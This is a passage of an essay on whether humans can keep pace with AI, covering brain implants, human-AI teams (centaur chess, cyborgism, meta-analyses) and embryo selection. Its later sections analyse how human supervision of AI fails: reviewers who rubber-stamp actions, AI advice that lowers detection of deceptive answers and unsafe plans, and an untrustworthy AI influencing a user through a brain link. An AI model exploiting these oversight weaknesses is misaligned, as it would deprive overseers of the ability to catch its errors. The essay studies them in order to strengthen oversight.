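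### How an implant works

Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes. To record them, a surgeon removes a small disc of skull, and a robot sews very thin threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* reports that Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads. A chip in the implant amplifies the signals, digitizes them and sends them wirelessly to a computer.

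A program called a decoder then works out what the person is trying to do. Suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, 30 times when the person tries to move a hand right and 10 times when they try to move it left. If the neuron fires 25 times in a second, the decoder moves the cursor right at half speed. A single neuron's firing is too noisy to rely on, so the decoder combines signals from hundreds of neurons. If their noise is independent, the error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of neurons, so halving the error takes four times as many.

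The decoder has to learn which neurons' activity corresponds to which intended movements. The person tries to make known movements, such as following a dot, while the decoder adjusts its weights. The signals drift over time, so this calibration has to be repeated. According to CHIP.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), Neuralink's participants used to spend an average of about 55 minutes a week on it.

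In October 2026 Neuralink announced that it had trained models on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain recordings, much as AI companies train language models on text. Some participants now need only 10 minutes of calibration a week, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes another experiment, in which engineers moved a model from one participant to a second, froze 99% of its weights and got better results than with the second participant's own decoder. Such transfers could help implants become common, because each new user could start with a model trained on earlier users' recordings.

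Speech decoders work on the same principle but record from brain areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx. The person tries to speak, the decoder estimates which sounds they intended, and a language model picks the most plausible sentence. *A Lost Voice Regained* describes a system that produces the 100 most likely sentences and then ranks them.

The methods described so far read from the brain. Writing to it means stimulating neurons so that the person perceives something. Neuralink's planned product Blindsight would send small electrical pulses to the visual cortex, where each pulse should produce a point of light. Enough points would form a coarse picture, according to Financial Express' *Neuralink unveils 'Telepathy', 'Blindsight'*. Writing is harder than reading because engineers have to produce a pattern that the brain itself can use, and can't rely on a decoder to sort out a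 messy signal afterwards.

### What the implants have achieved

A Neuralink participant known as P15 holds the cursor record, at 11.32 bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Neuralink claims in its 2 October post, reproduced by ETV Bharat (2026), that this is better than most able-bodied people can do. No outsider has checked the comparison, but it is plausible. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports Neuralink's own figure of 8 to 10 bits per second for able-bodied people using a mouse.

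Neuralink's speech result is newer and comes from one participant, who had lost the ability to speak. In his first week with the speech decoder, he produced 75 words a minute, and 5.8% of the words were wrong, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) contrasts company announcements like this one with the work of academic groups, which publish in peer-reviewed journals.

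Those groups have mostly had to choose between speed and accuracy. Brown University (2023) describes a study in *Nature* in which a woman with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, produced 62 words a minute. The decoder used a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got almost a quarter of her words wrong. A later participant with ALS reached 97.5% accuracy with a vocabulary of the same size, but at 31.6 words a minute. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports another approach, in which people imagine typing on an ordinary keyboard. One participant with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute this way, with 1.6% of the words wrong. If Neuralink's speech result holds up in more participants, it will be an advance on all three results.

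Brain implants already help the people who have them. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, is paralysed from the neck down. Before his implant, he controlled a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. Some of the implant's threads later slipped out of place in his brain. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) repeats the company's claims that signals improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after it changed its methods, and that it has recorded no serious harm from the device.

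### Is the link really the bottleneck?

For Arbaugh it clearly was. For a healthy person the answer depends on how fast people can produce information at all, which the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They count how many different things a person could have done in a given time and convert the number to bits. They get about 10 bits per second for tasks as different as typing, playing video games and solving Rubik's cubes. The senses take in around a billion bits per second, so almost all of the reduction happens inside the brain.

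Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second is suspiciously close to that. In the usual test, the screen shows a grid of *N* squares and highlights one, which the person has to select. Each correct selection earns log₂(*N* − 1) bits, and each wrong one cancels a correct one. On a grid of 900 squares, a correct selection is worth about 9.8 bits, so a score of 11.32 means about 1.15 correct selections a second. The person has to notice the new square, decide to go there and confirm the choice in less than a second, so a better implant couldn't save much time.

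The speech result gives a similar figure. If a word carries 10 bits, 75 words a minute is 12.5 bits per second, or about 12 after subtracting the wrong words. But 10 bits is generous, because English is quite predictable. Zheng and Meister use about 1 bit per letter, or 5 bits per word. The table shows how much the rate depends on this choice, before any deduction for errors.

| Way of producing words | Words a minute | Bits per second at 5 bits a word | Bits per second at 10 bits a word |
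|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined typing, spinal injury | 22 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Accurate speech decoder, ALS | 31.6 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Speech decoder of 2023, ALS | 62 | 5.2 | 10.3 |
| Neuralink's speech participant | 75 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Fast typist | 120 | 10 | 20 |
| Neuralink's goal | 140 | 11.7 | 23.3 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13.3 | 26.7 |

By Zheng and Meister's method of counting, the speech participant's rate is well below their figure of 10 bits per second. If each word counts as 10 bits, he exceeds that figure, but so does anyone having a conversation. He produces words at less than half the speed of ordinary speech, and even Neuralink's goal is slightly slower than ordinary speech.

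The cursor and speech figures aren't strictly comparable either. In the grid test, the computer chooses the square and the person only has to select it, so the score leaves out the work of deciding what to do. With speech, a language model fills in part of the sentence, so some of the information doesn't come from the brain. A record also shows someone's best performance, while Zheng and Meister try to estimate the rate people can sustain.

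Companies sometimes quote much larger numbers that don't measure how fast a user gives commands. Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, advertises more than 200 bits per second for its device, which is the rate the hardware can carry. The company's long-term data come from sheep, and it has only recently begun its first human study. If the figure is right, it suggests that engineers can build a link that carries information far faster than a person could produce it through deliberate choices.

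Suppose thinking limits how fast people work. Someone who spends four hours reading and thinking about a report and one hour typing it would still need four hours with an infinitely fast link between brain and computer, so they would be 1.25 times as fast. Someone who spends half the day typing would work twice as fast. These gains would be useful, but they would not be enough to keep up with machines whose abilities double several times a year.

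Musk disagrees, and wrote on 30 October that output from Telepathy, Neuralink's first product, will "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing" within a few years. He might be right if implants can transmit more than the deliberate actions that Zheng and Meister measure. The brain also handles a great deal of information that nobody consciously chooses, such as the constant corrections that keep a person upright. An implant could record much of this, but it would be of little use as an instruction to an AI system. Mental images are more promising. An architect might be able to send a rough picture of a building faster than she could describe or draw it, if the picture in her mind is detailed enough to be worth sending.

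Neuralink's own demonstration with Grok suggests that a faster link between brain and computer matters less as AI agents improve. The participant thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and Grok carries it out on his computer. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, the company presents this as a first example of what a faster link would allow. But a short sentence is enough to start hours of work by an AI agent, and people without implants can say the same sentence aloud. As agents get better at working alone, people need to send them less information.

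### Adding memory or computation

A better defence of implants is that they might do more than carry commands. If engineers could write to the brain well enough, an implant might add memory or computation and speed up thinking itself. Zheng and Meister's limit describes brains as they are, so it doesn't rule this out.

Researchers have shown much more modest results in humans. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the nerve from the ear, have given some hearing to more than a million people. In *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control*, Flesher and colleagues (2021) stimulated a paralysed man's brain whenever his robotic hand touched something, which roughly halved the time he needed to pick up and move objects. These devices replace a lost sense using pathways the brain already has for it.

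Brain stimulation has also improved memory in a few studies. *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat et al., 2018) reports that epilepsy patients recalled about 15% more words when given a pulse each time recordings suggested they were about to fail to memorise a word. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson et al., 2018) reports gains of roughly 35% from playing back patterns from each patient's own memory region. The patients already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and many had memory problems. Stimulation helped them store what they had seen but didn't supply any new knowledge, and it may do less for a healthy brain.

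Supplying knowledge through an implant would be much harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the problem in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A screen already puts information from the internet into a person's brain, and the visual system is very good at absorbing it. To be faster than reading, an implant would have to connect new facts to the person's existing beliefs and skills, and neuroscientists are far from understanding how the brain stores those.

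A chip that did arithmetic or searched the web and just gave its user the answer would save the few seconds it takes to use a phone. Understanding the answer faster would require changes to the brain's own connections. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post in favour of brain-computer interfaces, doubts that implants can make many of these changes in adults, because many differences in ability between people arise early in brain development.

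### Why implants may not keep pace

Yudkowsky and Soares support human augmentation but think it is hopeless as a way to keep up with AI. They compare it to building a cyborg horse to compete with Ford's Model T, which came out in 1908. A horse with enough machinery in it could in principle keep up with a racing car, but inventors would not have finished one in time for the Model T, even if they had started 20 years earlier.

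AI is easier to improve than a human brain for much the same reason that a car is easier to improve than a horse. Engineers can redesign any part of a car, while a horse has to stay alive through every modification. AI developers can copy a model, change it, test it thousands of times and discard it if it fails. Each new version of a brain implant needs animal tests, surgery on volunteers and years of follow-up, and if it fails, a surgeon may have to operate again.

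By January 2026 Neuralink's participants had passed 10 bits per second, and by October the record was 11.32, an increase of at most 13%. Over the same eight months or so, AI time horizons would have grown about fourfold if they doubled every four months. The two measures have different units, and a human limit may partly explain the implants' slower growth. Such a limit would further weaken the case that implants can help people keep up with AI.

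Even if implants work very well, the human share of the combined system may shrink. Suppose a person and an AI system contribute equally at first, and the AI's contribution then doubles every four months. After two years it is 64 times as large, and the person supplies about 1.5% of the total. De Garis makes the same argument about cyborgs, with more extreme numbers. The commenter on *We have to Upgrade* expects the enhancements now on offer to keep people competitive for a few weeks or months at most. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what use it would be to control ten computers by thought if an AI system controls a million and works ten thousand times faster.

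The human part of a merged system could direct it while contributing only a small share, as a chief executive directs a company while doing very little of its work, but only if the rest of the system obeys. A faster link doesn't produce obedience, so Musk's hope that merging would solve the control problem assumes that the AI system is already aligned. If the system is untrustworthy, a link that can write to the brain might be dangerous, because the system could influence its user directly. An aligned system could probably understand what people want from ordinary speech.

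Timing is another problem for the merger plan. *We have to Upgrade* guessed around early 2023 that people would need some 15 years to augment their minds substantially but would lose control of AI in about six. One commenter put the chance of meeting even the 15-year target at essentially zero, since nobody had a working prototype for raising intelligence in any animal. These are personal guesses with very wide margins of error. Still, the plan would require either a breakthrough in brain science or a long delay in AI. Neuralink's progress so far has been in decoding intended movements, not in raising intelligence.

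Yudkowsky and Soares argue that research on brain implants could leave people further behind AI. If scientists learned how the brain stores thoughts, AI researchers might use the discovery to build better AI before anyone finished a useful implant.

### Treatment is allowed, enhancement mostly isn't

Regulators treat brain implants as medical devices. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that on 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin LINK, a pivotal trial. A pivotal trial is the large study a company uses to show that a device is safe and effective for a stated purpose. People with ALS may be eligible. The implant remains experimental, and even a successful trial wouldn't automatically allow Neuralink to sell it.

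The FDA weighs a device's probable health benefits against its risks, which makes approval for healthy people very difficult. Suppose surgery seriously harms one patient in a hundred. A person who can't speak or move might reasonably accept that risk. If a million healthy people had the same operation, 10,000 would suffer serious harm, and the benefit to the rest would be control of a cursor about as fast as with a mouse. Neuralink would also need to test the implant on healthy volunteers first, and an ethics committee would have little reason to agree.

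However, American law doesn't forbid enhancement outright. Its definition of a medical device includes products meant to affect the body's structure or functions, and the FDA has approved breast implants for cosmetic use. Doctors may also use approved devices for unapproved purposes. Once a brain implant is approved to treat paralysis, a surgeon could therefore put one in a healthy patient, although the manufacturer couldn't advertise that use. Few healthy people would get one, because surgeons would risk malpractice suits and only the rich could easily pay.

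This barrier depends on the risk of surgery, so Merge Labs' approach could lower it. According to Inc. Russia, the company wants to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound. If a device didn't require opening the skull, a much smaller benefit to a healthy person could outweigh the harm. But if the molecules had to be injected, regulators would probably review them as drugs. The European Union already applies its medical-device rules to some brain stimulators that have no medical purpose, and since 2022 it has put the ones that work from outside the skull in its highest risk class.

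### Mental privacy

Other laws govern what companies may do with brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and information taken from it. Campaigners call such protections neurorights. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for recording brain waves, to delete the data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one. The court applied the protection even though the company was foreign and the device was much cruder than an implant.

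In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws generally treat it as sensitive, like genetic or health information, and give people more control over what companies do with it. The laws were mainly a response to consumer headsets. Participants in medical trials rely more on research rules and their consent forms for protection.

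Implants make the question more urgent because brain recordings are now valuable training data. Neuralink wants to pool data from all its participants, and its decoders improve as it collects more. Decoders may also come to read more than people mean to express. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one encoder that works for both attempted and imagined speech. Today's systems can't be used to read a stranger's mind, because a person has to cooperate to train them. But someone who uses an implant all day has no easy way to keep a thought out of the recording.

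The commenter on *We have to Upgrade* sees a possible use for brain implants in diplomacy. If American and Chinese leaders could verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AI treaty, one obstacle to an agreement would disappear. No existing device can do that, and few leaders would let a rival's engineers record their brain activity.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and protection of mental privacy, advises against non-medical use in children, whose brains are still developing, and warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity. Governments don't have to follow it, but those without any rules can use it as a common starting point.

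Most of these rules are about reading from the brain. If implants ever add memory or computation, lawmakers will also have to decide what an AI system may write to a person's brain, and who is responsible for what the person then does. A law about deleting data can't undo a change in someone's mind. Chile's constitution might cover such changes, because it requires technology to respect people's mental integrity.

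## People working with AI tools

Implants change the body so that people can make better use of computers. Changing the computer is much easier, and hundreds of millions of people already use AI tools that need no surgery. A person with such a tool usually does better than a person without one, but people stay useful alongside AI only if the person and the AI together also do better than the AI alone.

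### From Engelbart's clerk to cyborgism

The idea is older than the personal computer. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) imagined an architect working at a screen about three feet wide. The architect makes the design decisions, while a computer, which Engelbart calls a clerk, draws the building, keeps the architect's lists and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

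Engelbart saw the computer as one part of a system that extends people's abilities, along with language, working methods and training. He thought a new machine would help little until its users learned to think and work differently. He wanted researchers to go for the quickest gains first, starting with computer programming, and then use their improved abilities to achieve the next ones. AI companies now run a similar loop, also built largely around programming, but the tools do a growing share of the work.

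In early 2023 a group of alignment researchers proposed "cyborgism", in which people work closely with language models like GPT-3 that simply continue a text and have no stable goals of their own. Unlike de Garis's Cyborgs, these people would not attach anything to their brains. The group's main tool, Loom, generates several continuations at once and displays them as a tree. The researcher steers the model's ideas toward a goal by cutting off the useless branches and continuing the promising ones. The group hoped to speed up alignment research without building autonomous research assistants, because the abilities that make an assistant useful on long projects also make it more dangerous.

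The group acknowledged the weaknesses. Most of the evidence was personal experience, and the heaviest user of Loom admitted that GPT-3 was too weak to contribute much to alignment directly. The same tools would also help people who make AI more capable. Records of what researchers keep and discard are good training data for an agent that could make those choices itself. The person may not stay in charge, since one early user described losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text.

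Cyborgism is also limited by speed, because the work can go no faster than the researcher can read and choose. The rival plan is to let AI systems do most of the alignment research. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people should try extremely hard to automate this research, despite the many ways this could fail, because making superintelligence safe might take a great deal of work that may need to be finished quickly. Cyborgism therefore looks better the more time people have, and a slowdown would help it more than it would help the rival plan.

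### What happened in chess

Chess programs once needed human help but no longer do. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and introduced a form of chess for human-computer teams the next year. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, he played Veselin Topalov in the first such event, a six-game match in León, Spain, with each player consulting a chess program. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Topalov's program caught the tactical mistakes that Kasparov would normally have punished.

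In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In an article excerpted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the player's strength, much as Engelbart would have expected.

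These teams may have had an edge over the programs, but it is less clear than the story suggests and depends on how performance is measured. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by freestyle teams with 849 by computers, all from 2005 to 2008, using a later, stronger program to judge the moves. If teams and computers had been equally good, each would account for about half of the best 100 performances. The teams had 85 of the top 100 when performances were ranked by how often the moves matched the later program's choices, but slightly fewer than half when they were ranked by the size of the mistakes.

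Any edge that human-computer chess teams had soon shrank. In February 2010, Chow wrote in *AI in Chess/Kasparov* that the human contribution "keeps shrinking" and that future gains would come mainly from the machines. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the person had often decided which program to trust when two disagreed. The engines became too strong for that to help. Researchers later combined up to ten differently trained systems into one that played better than DeepMind's AlphaZero alone, with software doing the choosing.

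It is hard to prove that a person working with an AI tool now adds nothing. In correspondence chess, players can study a position with engines for days, but most games end in draws, so a small human contribution would hardly show in the results. A player who always accepts the engine's move does no harm but adds nothing.

*Cyborg Periods* generalises from such cases. Each field starts in a human period, may pass through a cyborg period in which teams beat both people and AI, and may end in an AI period in which people add little or get in the way. In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern as predicting that any useful combination of people and AI would last ten years at most. A commenter replied that chess, a game with limited options and no hidden information, is a poor guide to everything else people do. The objection is fair, because a chess program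 can play itself millions of times with a clear result each time, and nobody can score a research programme that way. But where a computer can check the answer, as in much of programming, the work is more like chess.

### What the experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. Pairs did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, an average pair would beat about 74% of unaided people. But the pairs did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, with a *g* of −0.23.

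The results depended on the kind of task. The pairs did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.27, when choosing among fixed options, but did better, by 0.19, when creating something, such as a text or an image. That gain could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. The pair beat both by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell behind the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments in which the same design produced both outcomes. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when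 to overrule the AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments predate frontier language models and mostly used programs that sort things into categories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect, a hint that human-AI pairs were improving.

The improvement hasn't shown up in newer work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By 26 October they had covered 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Without the outliers, that loss shrinks to 0.20.

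The second result is less solid than the first because it rests on only 54 experiments, since most researchers never tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Comparing the pair with whichever did better alone is also slightly unfair when the two are close, because luck partly determines which one counts as better. But peer review takes time, so many of the experiments must have used models much weaker than today's best. Stronger models would probably leave the pairs further behind.

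Pairs did relatively well, however, when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although studies that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with advice from a language model scored 0.534 on average, about 10% above the better of person and model working separately. An ordinary forecasting and ordering algorithm supported all three arrangements, so people with advice were sharing the work with both the model and the algorithm.

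### How much a person has to add

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the room for improvement in tasks that matter for controlling AI, such as detecting deceptive answers and unsafe plans. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Committees of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right on 78%.

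Nobody knows in advance which answer is right. Exactly one of the two is right on 28.2% of the questions, including 15.5% where the right answer is Sonnet's. To beat Sonnet alone, a supervisor choosing between the answers on those questions has to pick the right one more than 55% of the time (15.5/28.2). Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks and confidence measures. Even the best selection rule for each, chosen with hindsight, did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than the better source alone.

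The supervisor needs more skill as AI improves. If the people were right and the AI wrong on 1% of the questions, and the reverse were true on 30%, the supervisor would have to choose correctly between them 97% of the time. This is roughly what happened to chess players, who still had some good ideas that the engine lacked but could no longer tell which ones. The questions in this experiment also favour people, because Shi and colleagues selected tasks on which models still made many mistakes.

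### How much people still do in AI research

Whether people still contribute matters most in AI research, because recursive self-improvement is complete only when no human takes part. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

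This figure excludes failed tasks. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks and needed help with half of those, they would complete only 35% unaided. People also supervise the 26% of Anthropic's research work that the company says Claude "leads".

Both companies are reporting on themselves, and they have reasons to shade the numbers either way, since high automation impresses investors and human involvement reassures regulators. The two figures also measure different things, so they can't show which company relies more on its researchers. An intervention could be an idea that rescues an experiment or just permission to open another folder. To find out what people add, a company could randomly assign some projects to agents alone and others to agents working with researchers, then have outsiders judge the results without knowing which was which.

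Claude's share rose so steeply between February and August that the human role is probably shrinking fast, even if Anthropic's ratings are quite inaccurate. Six months of data is too little to predict when that role will end. If AI research follows the pattern of chess, companies will keep asking people to sign off on the work for some time after people have stopped improving the results.

### Improving the work or only approving it

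One argument for AI tools is that they leave a human in control. Someone who no longer improves the average result could still be worth keeping if she prevents a rare disaster, and that might justify a slightly slower or clumsier system. But she has to notice the disaster coming, and having her sign off on the final result doesn't show that she would.

Suppose one in 1,000 of an AI agent's actions is harmful. A reviewer who approves every action is right 99.9% of the time but prevents no harm. If she reviews 200 actions a day, she sees a harmful one only about once a week. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists declining vigilance after a run of accurate outputs as one way people fail in teams of people and AI. People may therefore supervise AI less carefully as it becomes more reliable.

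AI advice can make this worse. Shi and colleagues had a model help some of their raters, in one version by offering three possible answers with a short reason for each. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, and committees with this help were right 20.6% of the time. A second method, in which Google's Gemini split the task into parts and suggested answers, had a similar effect: the figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People with help did better on the questions that the models got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, even though they had become worse at catching the models' errors, which is the reason for having them there.

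To avoid this, the three answers appeared in random order, and raters couldn't see how confident the model was. In a test of deception, when the model's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list still chose the right one only 11% of the time. Raters' ability to recognise unsafe agent plans also fell, from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with the three answers and 84.9% with the divided tasks.

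The raters were online workers, and Shi and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the decline. Experts might be better at holding on to their own opinions, but they might also do so when the advice is good. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research in which people discounted an AI that was right.

Some remedies are fairly simple. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the AI's, because unaided judgements caught more errors. Companies could also mix known harmful actions in with the ones reviewers check and count how many they stop, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to luggage scans. Both take time, which a company racing its competitors is reluctant to spend. The waiting period that Amodei wants in law would at least let reviewers learn a new model's typical mistakes before it helps build the next one.

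Reviewers also need to remain able to do the work themselves. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students in Turkey an ordinary chatbot for maths practice. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but on a later exam without the chatbot they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

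Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

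Neither study is about AI researchers, whose work is different and who may practise more on their own. But a similar loss of skill among them would weaken a slowdown as well as supervision. When OpenAI stopped tool use by its most capable models in September, its staff had to work on the safeguards without those agents. The longer researchers leave experiments and debugging to agents, the harder such a stop becomes and the more reason they have to end it early.

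## Genetic enhancement and the rules that restrain it

Genetic enhancement would provide abilities that don't depend on AI tools, but only to people who haven't been born yet. Companies already sell its mildest form, embryo selection. Dozens of countries prohibit heritable editing, and nobody can yet do the repeated laboratory selection that might have much larger effects. Biologists have voluntarily held back parts of genetics since 1974, so the field also has half a century of experience with slowdowns.

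### From eggs to a ranking

Embryo selection begins with ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A woman takes hormones that ripen several eggs at once, a doctor collects them, and a laboratory fertilises them and grows the embryos for about five days. A technician then removes a few cells from each embryo and reads its DNA at many places where people commonly differ. Clinics have long tested embryos this way for serious diseases caused by a single gene. One cycle typically yields three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*).

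Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, so the laboratory calculates a polygenic score for each embryo. It multiplies the number of copies the embryo has of each variant (0, 1 or 2) by that variant's estimated effect, then adds up the results. An embryo with two copies of a variant worth 0.3 points and one copy of a variant worth −0.2 gets 0.4 points from those two variants. The estimates come from studies that compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of adults with their test results or years of schooling. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score, or weigh that score against other things, such as disease risks.

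### What the best of ten is worth

The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = *m* × √(*r*²/2) × 15

where *m* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), *n* is the number of embryos, *r*² is the share of the variance in intelligence that the score explains, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The formula halves the variance because the embryos are siblings. About half of the variation in scores is between families, and parents can choose only within their own.

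With ten embryos, *m* is 1.54. If the score explains 10% of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × 0.224 × 15, or about 5 IQ points. Each additional embryo adds less, so *m* reaches only 2.51 with 100 embryos and 3.24 with 1,000. Better scores help more, but the gain grows with the square root of the variance explained, so a score has to explain four times as much variance to double the gain.

Published estimates differ mainly in how good a score they assume. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated a gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos. Parents would get the full 11.5 points only if the score predicted those differences perfectly, which in the formula means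 that it explains half of the variance in IQ.

Karavani and colleagues used a real score, which explained 4.3% of the variance among 919 young Greek men. They simulated children for randomly matched couples and found a gain of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five. The formula gives slightly more, as the table shows.

| Share of variance explained | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos |
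|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (Karavani and colleagues) | 2.6 points | 3.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | 8.4 points |
| 19% (one company's claim within families) | 5.4 points | 7.1 points | 11.6 points |
| 50% (Shulman and Bostrom's assumption) | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

The two papers disagree less than their reputations suggest, because Shulman and Bostrom examined how good selection could become, while Karavani and colleagues examined how good it was in 2019. Even Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, according to the abstract in *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

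### Strangers and siblings

Polygenic scores can be much less predictive among siblings than among unrelated people. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores explain up to 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. Some of this predictive power comes from family circumstances. Parents who pass on variants associated with schooling often also provide books, money and a good neighbourhood, and these advantages would be the same for all of a couple's embryos. The historian Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans, about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of colour.

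*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that choosing among ten embryos with even a perfect polygenic score based on common variants would gain only about 6 IQ points. This limit comes from a large study of siblings, which estimated that common variants directly explain 14% of the variance in IQ within families. More data would improve scores only up to that limit.

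The 19% in the table comes from Nucleus Genomics, an American company, and seems to exceed the ceiling, probably because Nucleus corrects for noise in the test. If 60% of the variation in test results reflects real ability, then explaining 19% of the variance in ability means explaining only about 11% of the variance in test results. The expected gain would be 5.5 points on the test and 7.1 in underlying ability. The correction is reasonable, since parents care about ability and not about one test, but it makes the company's figure look further from its critics' than it is.

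*Science fictions* describes an analysis of British data in which genetic variants' direct effects on a person's IQ had a correlation of −0.59 with their apparent effects through the parents. If this were real, variants that directly lower a child's IQ would tend to raise it through the way the parents bring the child up. The essay suggests that hidden confounding is a more likely explanation. Until someone finds the cause, nobody can be sure exactly what a score selects for.

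### What Nucleus sells

Nucleus began offering embryo testing in June 2025 for $5,999. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* criticised the service's marketing for claiming more than the science supported. The company says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits including height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

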